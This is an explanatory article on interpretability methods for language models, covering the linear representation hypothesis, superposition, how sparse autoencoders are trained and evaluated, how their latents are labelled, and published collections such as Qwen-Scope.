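# Decomposing neural network activations: sparse autoencoders, linear maps and their assumptions

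## Activations as sums of directions

A large language model produces text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers called activations. It computes one for each word it reads at each stage of processing. People can't read activations directly, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work inside, have developed several techniques for rewriting an activation as a sum of parts that a person can name, such as a certain amount of "gratitude" plus a certain amount of "French". Researchers use these decompositions to explain a model's outputs, to look for reasoning that the model doesn't write out, and to change its behaviour by adding or removing a part.

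Some techniques learn their parts from millions of activations, while others take them from the model's vocabulary or from example passages. They all use the same simple algebra and make the same disputable assumption about how models store information.

### From a sentence to an activation

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces the transformer, the standard design for large language models, with the unfinished sentence "So long and thanks for". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each of the five words can count as one token, with its own token position. A lookup table then gives each token a starting vector, which is a list of numbers or, equivalently, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The original 2017 transformer used 512 numbers per token, and large models can use tens of thousands.

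These vectors pass through a stack of layers, a dozen in a small model and 96 or more in a large one. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "for" can receive information from "thanks" and "So long". A feedforward network then processes each position separately.

A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes a new vector and adds it to the old one, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers read from it and add to it. After any number of layers, then,

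activation = starting vector + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

At the bottom of the stack, the vector at "for" encodes little more than the fact that the token is "for". At the top, the model turns the vector into a prediction by rescaling it and multiplying it by a fixed matrix called the unembedding. This matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the rescaled vector (multiply the matching entries, then add up). A last step turns the scores into probabilities, and "all" should get a high one. The activations in between are the interesting ones because they hold what the model has computed so far but not yet turned into a word.

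Reading the numbers one at a time doesn't help. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and rotating every matrix that touches it to match, would give a model with identical behaviour but different numbers in each position. No single entry is special, so researchers have to look for directions in the space, whatever way they point.

### The form all the methods share

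Write h for an activation. Every method covered here reports something of the form

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ + r

Each d is a direction, usually a vector of length 1. Each a is a coefficient, the amount of that direction present. A direction together with its coefficient is a component, and r is the remainder, the part of the activation that the chosen components do not rebuild. For the position "for" in the middle of a model, someone might report 2.2 of "thanking", 1.4 of "saying goodbye" and 0.9 of "Douglas Adams", whose novel the phrase comes from, plus a remainder. (Those figures are invented.)

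The equation holds for any directions and coefficients, since r makes up the difference. Writing an activation this way therefore assumes nothing. All of a method's assumptions come from three choices that its designer has to make.

Methods differ in how they obtain the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a large sample of activations, a lens derives them from the unembedding, and other methods average the activations from passages that share a concept. The full set of available directions is called the dictionary. If the dictionary has no direction for a concept, that concept ends up in the remainder or, worse, spread across the nearest directions.

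The simplest rule for setting the coefficients takes the dot product of the activation h with each direction separately. Another rule chooses all the coefficients together to make the sum as close to h as possible, possibly with a limit on how many can be nonzero. The two rules give the same coefficients when the directions are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and there is no limit. Otherwise the coefficients can be very different, as an example below shows.

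Each direction in a lens belongs to a vocabulary token, which gives it its name. The directions of a sparse autoencoder start without labels, so a person or another model has to look at the passages where each one is active and guess what it represents. A direction built from example passages takes the label that the person who chose them had in mind. A wrong label can't be detected from the algebra, because changing "thanking" to "politeness" leaves every number the same.

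### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that a network's activations split into parts that people can name. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, even though layers add their outputs together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis its current form. Under its definition, a representation is linear if each concept has its own direction and the activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by the concept's strength. Only this step from concepts to activation has to be a sum, so the network can compute the concepts from the text in an arbitrarily complicated way.

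The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", but the results are inconsistent. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), one set of word vectors reached 75% accuracy on analogy tests of this kind but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark. Evidence from vision is cleaner. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the first two activations was close to the third. The pattern held statistically across ten further examples and did not appear in the raw pixels. For language models, Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions for sentiment, for the latitude and longitude of places, and for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening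 the bridge direction made the model write about the bridge.

All this supports a weak version of the hypothesis, that many concepts are directions. The strong version holds that everything the model computes with is a direction, which no number of successful examples can prove. There are also reasons to think it is false. Some concepts lie on curves, such as the days of the week, which researchers found arranged in a circle. Linear maps also seem to capture some relations but not others. Lee and colleagues describe work in which a linear map takes a model's activation for a country to its activation for the capital, but no comparable map works for companies and their chief executives, although the model has learned both relations well.

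Defenders of the hypothesis can account for some of these cases by changing what counts as a concept, and sometimes the change is clearly right. When researchers looked for the board state inside a small model trained on records of Othello games, linear readouts for "black stone" and "white stone" were only 62–75% accurate, while readouts for "my stone" and "your stone" were 99% accurate. But if defenders can always switch to another list of concepts, the hypothesis is hard to refute. This is the main complaint Lee and colleagues make about the weak version.

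Another argument against the strong version applies even after any such relabelling. A system can follow a rule without containing anything that represents the rule. For example, a chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of continuations favoured it, and the reason need not be encoded in any vector. If language models do some of their work in this way, even a complete list of directions would not fully explain the model. Decomposition is still a good way to find things in a model, but it is a much weaker basis for concluding that something is absent.

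Even the weak version covers several claims, including that a linear readout can measure the concept and that adding the direction to an activation changes the output accordingly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. This difference matters in practice. If a linear readout for a concept exists, one still exists after any invertible stretching of the space, but two perpendicular concepts generally stay perpendicular only if the space is rotated, not stretched. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone invoking the hypothesis should name the model, the layer, the concept and the data, and it seems right to look for these details when reading results too.

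### Superposition

A space of n dimensions can have only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a model plausibly needs to represent far more concepts than that. However, *thoughts on toy models of superposition* notes that a high-dimensional space contains vastly more than n directions that are almost perpendicular. Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions by using these almost perpendicular directions.

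Two concepts can be read out separately even if their directions are not perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with the concepts "cat" and "happy". If "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (0.71, 0.71), then a happy cat is (1.71, 0.71). The dot product of this activation with the "cat" direction is 1.71 instead of 1, because "happy" contributes 0.71. The dot product with (1, −1) is 1 for the happy cat and 0 for "happy" alone. The best vector for reading out a concept can therefore differ from the direction that the concept adds.

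These exact readouts are not possible for every concept once there are more concepts than dimensions. For example, five concepts can have directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, with each concept read by a dot product. If only the concept at 0 degrees is present, with strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31 and the other two are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the correct concept. But if the concepts at 0 and 144 degrees are both present with strength 1, each has a reading of 0.19, so the same step removes them both. It leaves the concept at 72 degrees, which is absent but has a reading of 0.62. The scheme therefore works well only when concepts rarely occur together.

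Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn this trade-off in training. They trained networks to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were usually present, the networks kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the concepts were mostly absent, the networks stored more than two and tolerated the interference. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far this applies to real models. Real models do at least face pressure to do the same. The 2021 transformer paper calculates that halfway up a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons (individual computing units) as the residual stream has dimensions.

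Superposition makes it harder to estimate a direction from examples. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a direction recovered from a limited set of contrasting passages may carry traces of other concepts that happen to occur in the data. For example, passages that thank someone also tend to be polite, and many come at the end of letters, so a gratitude direction estimated from them could partly reflect politeness or letter endings.

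### One activation, two decompositions

Suppose a dictionary for a two-dimensional space contains (1, 0), labelled "thanking", (0, 1), labelled "saying goodbye", and (0.71, 0.71), labelled "Douglas Adams". The activation at "for" is (1, 1). One correct decomposition is

(1, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

and another, up to rounding, is

(1, 1) = 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71)

Both decompositions leave a remainder of zero. So does any weighted average of the two, such as half of each. Taking the activation's dot product with each direction separately would give the three concepts coefficients of 1, 1 and 1.41, and the resulting components add up to (2, 2), twice the activation.

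The activation can be decomposed equally well into thanks and goodbye or into Douglas Adams. A preference for fewer components selects Douglas Adams, and sparse autoencoders are trained with this preference. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which uses one direction per vocabulary token, acknowledges that with more directions than dimensions there is "no unique way" to decompose an activation. The paper allows only sums of a few directions with nonnegative coefficients, and calls the number of directions allowed somewhat arbitrary.

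Preferring the sparsest decomposition is justified if few concepts are active at once and the directions are suitably spread out, because the sparsest decomposition is then the true one. This result comes from the mathematics of compressed sensing, and Klindt and colleagues build their case on it. With three directions in two dimensions, however, the guarantee covers only activations that contain a single concept. If earlier layers added "thanking" and "saying goodbye" separately, the sparsest decomposition is wrong but still fits the activation perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

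More data would help with a different question, whether to include the diagonal direction in the dictionary. The direction saves one component each time (1, 1) occurs, so it is useful if (1, 1) is very common but hardly worth including if (1, 1) occurs once in a million activations. Even so, the frequency matters only because of the same preference for short sums.

### Variance explained

The usual score for a decomposition is the share of variance it explains. Over a large sample of activations,

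variance explained = 1 − (sum of |r|²) / (sum of |h − mean|²)

where |r| is the length of the remainder and "mean" is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect rebuilding, and 0 means doing no better than guessing the average every time. A single concept can have a score too. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) defines it as the proportion of the total variance that one can account for by knowing only that concept's value for each input.

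Explained variance weights each coordinate by its variance, regardless of its effect on the output. If two coordinates are uncorrelated, and the first has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, a decomposition that rebuilds only the first explains 99% of the variance. But if the next layer depends only on the second, the decomposition has missed everything that matters to the output.

Trained networks show a milder form of this. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that had to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both as yes-or-no classifications from its last internal layer. In that layer, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A method that keeps the directions of greatest variance would show the easy property clearly and lose most of the hard one, although the task depended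 on both.

The opposite error is also possible, because information can be present and easy to read out without affecting the model's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites findings that models encode linguistic properties their training task did not require, and that the accuracy of a readout need not track how much the information matters to behaviour. Lee and colleagues therefore separate the claim that a model forms a linear representation from the claim that it uses one. Evidence for use requires changing the concept inside the activation, letting the model run on, and checking whether the output changes to match.

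## Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from the model's own activations, without a list of concepts to look for. Researchers collect activations from a large amount of text and train a small network to rebuild each one as a sum of a few directions. They assume that the directions that best rebuild the activations are the ones the model uses. This assumption may be wrong, because the sum with the fewest directions may not be the one the model computed. But the method needs no human labels until the end, and it produces tens of thousands of candidate directions at once.

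### Choosing the model, the layer and the text

An SAE works for one model and usually for one place inside it. Most researchers train on the residual stream after a particular layer, though some train on what the layer's attention or feedforward part adds to the stream. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, chose a point five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4 and three-quarters of the way through the much smaller GPT-2 small. They reasoned that a layer near the end should contain many concepts without being specialised for predicting the next token. Researchers looking for a particular concept can't know in advance which layer represents it most clearly, so they have good reason to train SAEs for several layers or use a published collection that covers them all.

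The text used to train the autoencoder limits what its dictionary can contain. If none of the text concerns tax law, the autoencoder cannot learn a direction for tax law. General web text is the usual choice. Passage length also matters. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens and suspected that these were too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

The researcher then runs the model over the text and records the activation at every token position. Each position is one training example (*DLM-Scope*, 2026), so the SAE processes the vectors at "thanks" and "for" separately, with no information about which came first. Researchers commonly use half a billion examples. At 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, these take up about 4 terabytes, so some researchers generate the activations during training instead of storing them.

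A few activations should be left out of training. The first token of a text often has an activation far longer than the others, and because training minimises squared error, an activation 100 times longer than usual can contribute 10,000 times as much to the loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists three open collections, Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, that leave out start, end and padding tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removes the first token and any activation more than ten times a reference length. Anyone who later applies such an SAE should skip the same positions, because it wasn't trained to reconstruct them. They should also apply any rescaling used in training. Gao and colleagues shifted and rescaled every activation to length 1 before training, so their SAEs give wrong coefficients on raw activations.

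### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE consists of two equations. The encoder computes the coefficients from the activation h, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the coefficients:

a = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here a is a list with one coefficient per latent, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation, so the remainder is h − ĥ. Each latent has a row in W_enc, used to compute its coefficient from the activation, and a column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The function σ sets most of the coefficients to zero. The simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The vector b_enc shifts each latent's input to σ up or down. The vector b_dec is a constant part of every reconstruction and belongs to no latent.

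The encoder and decoder are separate matrices because the best vector for reading a concept's coefficient can differ from the direction the concept adds. In the earlier happy cat example, an encoder with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1.41) computes coefficients of 1 and 1 from the activation (1.71, 0.71). The decoder then adds one "cat", (1, 0), and one "happy", (0.71, 0.71), to recover the activation.

The researcher fixes the number of latents, called the width, before training. A width of 65,536 is typical for activations of 4,096 numbers, and the two matrices then hold over half a billion weights. Training repeats one step many times: run a few thousand activations through both equations, compute a loss, and change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The general form of the loss is

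loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (sparsity penalty) + (a term for unused latents)

where λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. The squared error alone would be useless. With 8,192 latents for 4,096 dimensions, an SAE could use one latent for the positive values and one for the negative values of each entry. It would rebuild every activation perfectly and explain nothing. Whatever makes the directions interpretable has to come from the pressure to use few of them.

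### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Ideally the penalty would be the number of nonzero coefficients. But a small change to a weight usually leaves that number unchanged, so it can't guide a training method that improves the weights through small changes. The first SAEs for language models therefore penalised the sum of the coefficients (the L1 norm). This sum falls smoothly as the coefficients fall, and penalising it pushes many of them to zero.

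It also makes the remaining ones too small. Suppose that an activation contains one concept with strength x = 2 and that the SAE has already learned the right direction. The coefficient a should then be 2. With λ = 0.4, however, training minimises

(a − 2)² + 0.4|a|

For positive a, the slope of this expression is 2(a − 2) + 0.4, which is zero at a = 1.8. The loss there is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the correct coefficient of 2, so the penalty makes the loss lowest at a coefficient that is 0.2 too small.

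When a concept's strength x is above λ/2, the best coefficient is x − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the penalty subtracts 0.2 from each of these coefficients, so a concept of strength 0.5 gets a coefficient of 0.3, which is 40% too low. A concept of strength 0.15 gets a coefficient of zero. Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived this constant reduction in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and pointed out that it removes weak concepts entirely. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call the effect shrinkage in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

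Scaling the coefficients back up after training helps only partly. Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, kept the same active latents for each activation, and recomputed the coefficients to minimise the error. In the SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the coefficients tended to rise, as expected from the arithmetic, but the error remained higher than in SAEs trained without the penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that this is because the penalty can distort the directions as well as the coefficients.

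Training can also lower an L1 penalty without making the coefficients any sparser. Halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The usual fix is to hold every decoder direction at length 1.

### Rules with a cutoff

Even without the penalty, ReLU doesn't reliably separate weak readings from false ones. In the earlier example with five concepts around a circle, subtracting 0.31 from every reading removes the false ones but also lowers the true one from 1 to 0.69. Newer rules instead keep the full value of readings above a cutoff and set the rest to zero.

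TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models, keeps the k largest readings at each token position. It needs no sparsity penalty, so the loss is the squared error plus the term for unused latents, and shrinkage disappears. Choosing k also directly sets L0, the average number of active latents. At equal L0, Gao and colleagues measured lower errors with TopK than with ReLU, and the advantage grew with the autoencoder's width. TopK's weakness is that every position gets exactly k latents, however much or little its activation contains.

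BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between activations. For a batch of n activations, it keeps the n × k largest readings in the batch, so k becomes an average. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) reports that one such SAE used a single latent at some positions and more than 80 at others. The positions with very few were mostly start-of-text tokens, where there is little to represent. This rule would be awkward to use after training, because the same activation could get different coefficients in different batches. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace it with one fixed threshold for all latents, which they estimate from the smallest readings kept in a number of batches.

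JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) directly penalises the number of active latents, which the L1 norm only approximates. Both this number and a latent's output jump at the threshold, so the method averages over many activations to train it. Raising a threshold slightly makes no difference to most activations, but in a large sample a few readings lie just above it and drop to zero. Training uses the readings in a narrow window around the threshold to estimate how much the latent reduces squared error there. The threshold goes up if this reduction is less than λ, the penalty for each active latent, and down if it is greater.

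The table shows each rule applied to the same invented values for four latents at two token positions. All four rules leave four nonzero coefficients in total, an average of two per position (an L0 of 2).

| Rule | Position 1: 3.0, 2.0, 1.2, 0.3 | Position 2: 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a shift of −0.5 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.7, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.4, 0, 0 |
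| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.2, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.2 | 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0.3 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |

All of the cutoff rules beat ReLU with L1, but it is much less clear which of them is best. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, the JumpReLU paper reports errors equal to TopK's or slightly lower. On GPT-2 small, Bussmann and colleagues report lower errors for BatchTopK than for TopK or JumpReLU. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again had lower errors than JumpReLU, but when the researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model, the model's predictions suffered less with BatchTopK only at an L0 of 16, the lowest they tried. These differences are small, and the people who measured them had in each case invented one of the rules being compared. Convenience is a better reason to choose one rule over another. TopK and BatchTopK reach a chosen L0 on the first attempt, whereas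 JumpReLU with this loss needs several runs with different values of λ.

### The nested loss

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the error term and can use any of these rules. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE whose 65,536 latents had a fixed order. The loss was the sum of five squared errors, from reconstructing each activation with only the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all of them.

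Nesting is meant to preserve general concepts. An ordinary SAE can use one fewer active latent by folding "punctuation" into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, but then no latent represents punctuation in general. In a nested SAE, the early latents must reconstruct the activation without the specialised ones, so training favours broad directions for them.

At an L0 of 40, the nested SAE explained 70% of the variance, against 72% for plain BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. On a test with first letters of words, the rate at which specialised latents took over cases from a general one fell from 0.49 to 0.05. The lower explained variance and longer training seem acceptable for anyone who wants to find concepts and not just compress activations. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that separate training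 runs may not arrive at the same general latents.

### A complete recipe

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) gives full settings for an SAE trained on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The SAE has 65,536 latents and uses BatchTopK with k = 80. It trains on 500 million activations from web text in batches of 2,048, or about 244,000 steps. The learning rate, which scales the change to the weights at each step, rises to 0.00005 over the first 1,000 steps, stays there until 80% of the way through training, and then falls steadily. After every step, the code resets the decoder directions to length 1. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same amount of data, with widths of 16,384 and 65,536 and an L0 of 80 or 160. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses twice as much data, a billion positions, for an SAE on Qwen3.5-9B.

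The recipe also includes the loss term for unused latents. In a large SAE, many latents stop being active early in training and then never improve, because a latent with a coefficient of zero has no effect on the error. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens, and they saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. To reduce this, they train the dead latents with the highest readings, typically 512 of them, to rebuild the remainder that the active latents leave. The error of this second reconstruction is added to the loss with a small weight, usually 1/32. They also set each latent's encoder row equal to its decoder direction at the start of training. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in an SAE with 16 million latents were dead.

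### Choosing the width

A wider SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately at the same L0, so reconstruction error alone never gives a reason to stop adding latents. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited latents and k = 1 could have a separate direction for every possible activation. It would have zero error but would amount to a list of the data.

Compute is one limit on the width of an SAE. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grows roughly as the width to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, doubling the width requires about 1.6 times as many tokens and about twice as much compute per token, so the total compute roughly triples. But larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error at a fixed k.

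The other limit on widening an SAE is that the added latents may not represent anything new. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when researchers doubled an SAE's width, only about a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts. The rest represented similar concepts to the smaller SAE's latents, but more sparsely. In practice, people often set the width to a multiple of the activation's size, commonly 16 times, by convention rather than for a theoretical reason.

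### Choosing L0

A higher L0 also lowers the error, but it gives a person more components to read. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, two Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. One left 23% of the variance unexplained with 38 active latents, and the other left 19% with 76. Researchers usually plot this trade-off and treat every point on the curve as legitimate.

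Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that too low an L0 makes an SAE mix concepts together in its latents as well as leave some out. They generated artificial activations from 50 concepts with known, perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 11 concepts were present at a time, and the presence of one made others more or less likely. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the directions exactly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others were mixtures. With an L0 of 5, every latent included parts of other concepts, according to how often the concepts occurred together.

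Training favours the mixtures because they can reduce the squared error when the SAE may use only a few latents. Suppose that "thanking" occurs with "politeness" 80% of the time and alone otherwise, each with strength 1, and that the SAE may use only one latent at a time. If the latent adds only "thanking", the squared error is 1 whenever "politeness" is also present, or 0.8 on average. If it adds "thanking" plus 0.8 of "politeness", the error is 0.04 when "politeness" is present and 0.64 when it is absent. The average is then 0.16, so the mixed direction is wrong but has one-fifth of the error of the correct one.

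The same thing happened in the experiment, where at an L0 of 5 the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that the researchers built from the true directions. In a smaller test with five concepts, two of them present on average, they started an SAE at the true directions and set its L0 to 1.8, and training still moved it away from them. SAEs also mix concepts that rarely occur together, but with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the hypothetical case of a "French poetry" latent that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

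Nobody knows the true directions in real models, so one proposed measure relies on the decoder directions, which should be more alike if latents share parts of the same concepts. It is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. In one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 latents, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that point also did best on a benchmark of over 100 tasks in which a simple classifier predicts a property of the text from a few latents. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

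The benchmark result makes the warning hard to dismiss, but an L0 of 200 is not a general recommendation, because it comes from single layers of two small models. For Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust the measure more for ruling out low values than for finding the best one. There may also be no single right value. At an L0 of 750, the setting appeared too high for some latents and too low for others, which favours JumpReLU's separate thresholds. The idea of a correct L0 also assumes that activations contain a definite list of concepts stored as directions, which is guaranteed only in the artificial data, because it was built that way.

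The sensible procedure is to train SAEs at several values of L0 and check them on a task with known answers. When in doubt, it's better to start with L0 too high than too low. In the artificial data, an SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training recovered the right directions, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

### One pass or a separate search

Once training has fixed a dictionary, the SAE's encoder computes the coefficients for a new activation in one pass, with a matrix multiplication and a cutoff. Sparse coding, the older approach, instead solves an optimisation problem for each activation to find the coefficients that best balance error against sparsity. The encoder is a learned approximation of this search, which statisticians call amortised because the computation used to train it is spread over all later uses. The amortisation gap is how far the encoder's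 coefficients fall short of the best ones.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that the amortisation gap can't be zero for an encoder of this form if two or more concepts can be present at once and there are more concepts than dimensions. The theorem covers cases in which a search would find the right answer.

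Three concepts with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in a plane show how an encoder can fail even when every activation has exactly one correct decomposition, as is the case here if at most two concepts are present and coefficients can't be negative. When the concept at 0 degrees is present with strength 1, its latent should have a coefficient of 1, whether the concept is alone or paired with either of the others. The encoder computes this coefficient from a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. For the result to be 1 in all three cases, adding either of the other directions must not change it. This requires all the weights to be zero, which makes the result 1 even when the concept is absent. Using each direction as its own encoder row gives the right coefficient for one concept alone, but for a pair it gives 0.5 for each concept instead of 1.

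It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In artificial data with 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues found that coefficients from sparse coding correlated over 10% better with the true ones than an SAE's did. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports a much larger gap, also on artificial data, with a search recovering the true coefficients almost perfectly while SAEs levelled off at correlations of 0.2 to 0.5. For language models, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept trained dictionaries fixed and replaced only the encoder. The new encoder repeatedly picks the direction that best matches what remains of the activation, then recomputes the coefficients. On Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 1B, this largely closed the gap to a better dictionary. However, these dictionaries use unusually few learned numbers to save storage, and the gap was largest where they saved the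 most, so ordinary SAEs may gain less.

The search is also slow. On one graphics processor, it handled 13,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.8 million for the encoder. At those speeds, 500 million tokens would take the search almost 11 hours and the encoder under 5 minutes. The encoder is therefore more practical for scanning large collections of text, and the search can be saved for the few activations that a conclusion depends on. If the two disagree about which latents are active, the encoder's list is not a safe basis for an explanation.

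*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points to a more expressive encoder as another remedy, since the size of the gap depends on how expressive the encoder is. O'Neill and colleagues tested an encoder with one additional layer on GPT-2 small. Automatic labels fitted its latents much better, with a median score of 0.83 compared with around 0.6 for the ordinary SAE. Sparse coding also scored around 0.6, so a better search did not by itself make the latents easier to label, though the researchers suspected that they had not tuned sparse coding well.

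### Labelling the latents

Training produces tens of thousands of directions, identified only by number. To find out what latent 6,159 represents, for example, a researcher runs the SAE over a large amount of text and collects the passages where that latent has its highest coefficients. A person can read the passages and guess what the latent represents if there are only a few to label, but researchers use a language model to do this for a whole dictionary.

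O'Neill and colleagues describe a standard version. For each latent, they took the 10 tokens with the highest coefficients out of 13.1 million, together with the vocabulary tokens whose scores the latent's direction raises or lowers most. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a short explanation from this material. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which of at least ten new passages activated the latent, as half of them did. The explanation's score combines precision, the share of predicted activations that are real, with recall, the share of real activations that GPT-4o predicted.

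A label can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" scored well. Every passage that activated the unit contained "stop", so recall was perfect. The mistake shows only in passages that contain "stop" in other phrases, and a random sample of inactive passages will rarely include one. Choosing inactive passages that fit the label makes the test stricter.

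Labels based on the strongest examples can also mislead because a latent can be active for different reasons at lower coefficients. Gao and colleagues found that many randomly chosen activations of their GPT-4 latents did not yet fit a single concept. Sampling passages from the whole range of coefficients, as O'Neill and colleagues suggest, gives a more representative set of examples.

Someone who already has a concept in mind can search for latents that match it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes running the SAE on one set of passages with the concept and another without it, then ranking the latents by the difference in their average coefficients. This avoids labelling the whole dictionary, though the top latent may respond to some other difference between the two sets.

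### From the first dictionaries to Qwen-Scope

Sparse coding dates from the 1990s, when neuroscientists used it to model how the visual cortex represents images. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and, separately, Cunningham and colleagues showed that SAEs could find interpretable directions in small language models. In 2024, researchers applied the method to commercial models. Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, although only 12 million were alive, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope the same year, with SAEs for every layer of the two smaller models in its open Gemma 2 family. Since then, most people have been able to start from a published SAE instead of training one.

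Qwen-Scope, a current example, has two SAEs for every layer of seven models, 544 in total. All of them are TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per activation | Latents per SAE | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
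| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5,120 | 80K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 32K or 128K | 50 (32K), 100 (128K) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 2,048 | 32K or 128K | 50 (32K), 100 (128K) |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Their wider SAEs also have the higher L0, so comparing the two versions can't separate the effects of width and L0. For the other models only L0 changes, so comparing the two versions is an easy way to check whether a latent depends on L0. Both L0 values are well below the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for two smaller models. This is a reason to test whether the Qwen latents are mixtures, though it doesn't show that they are.

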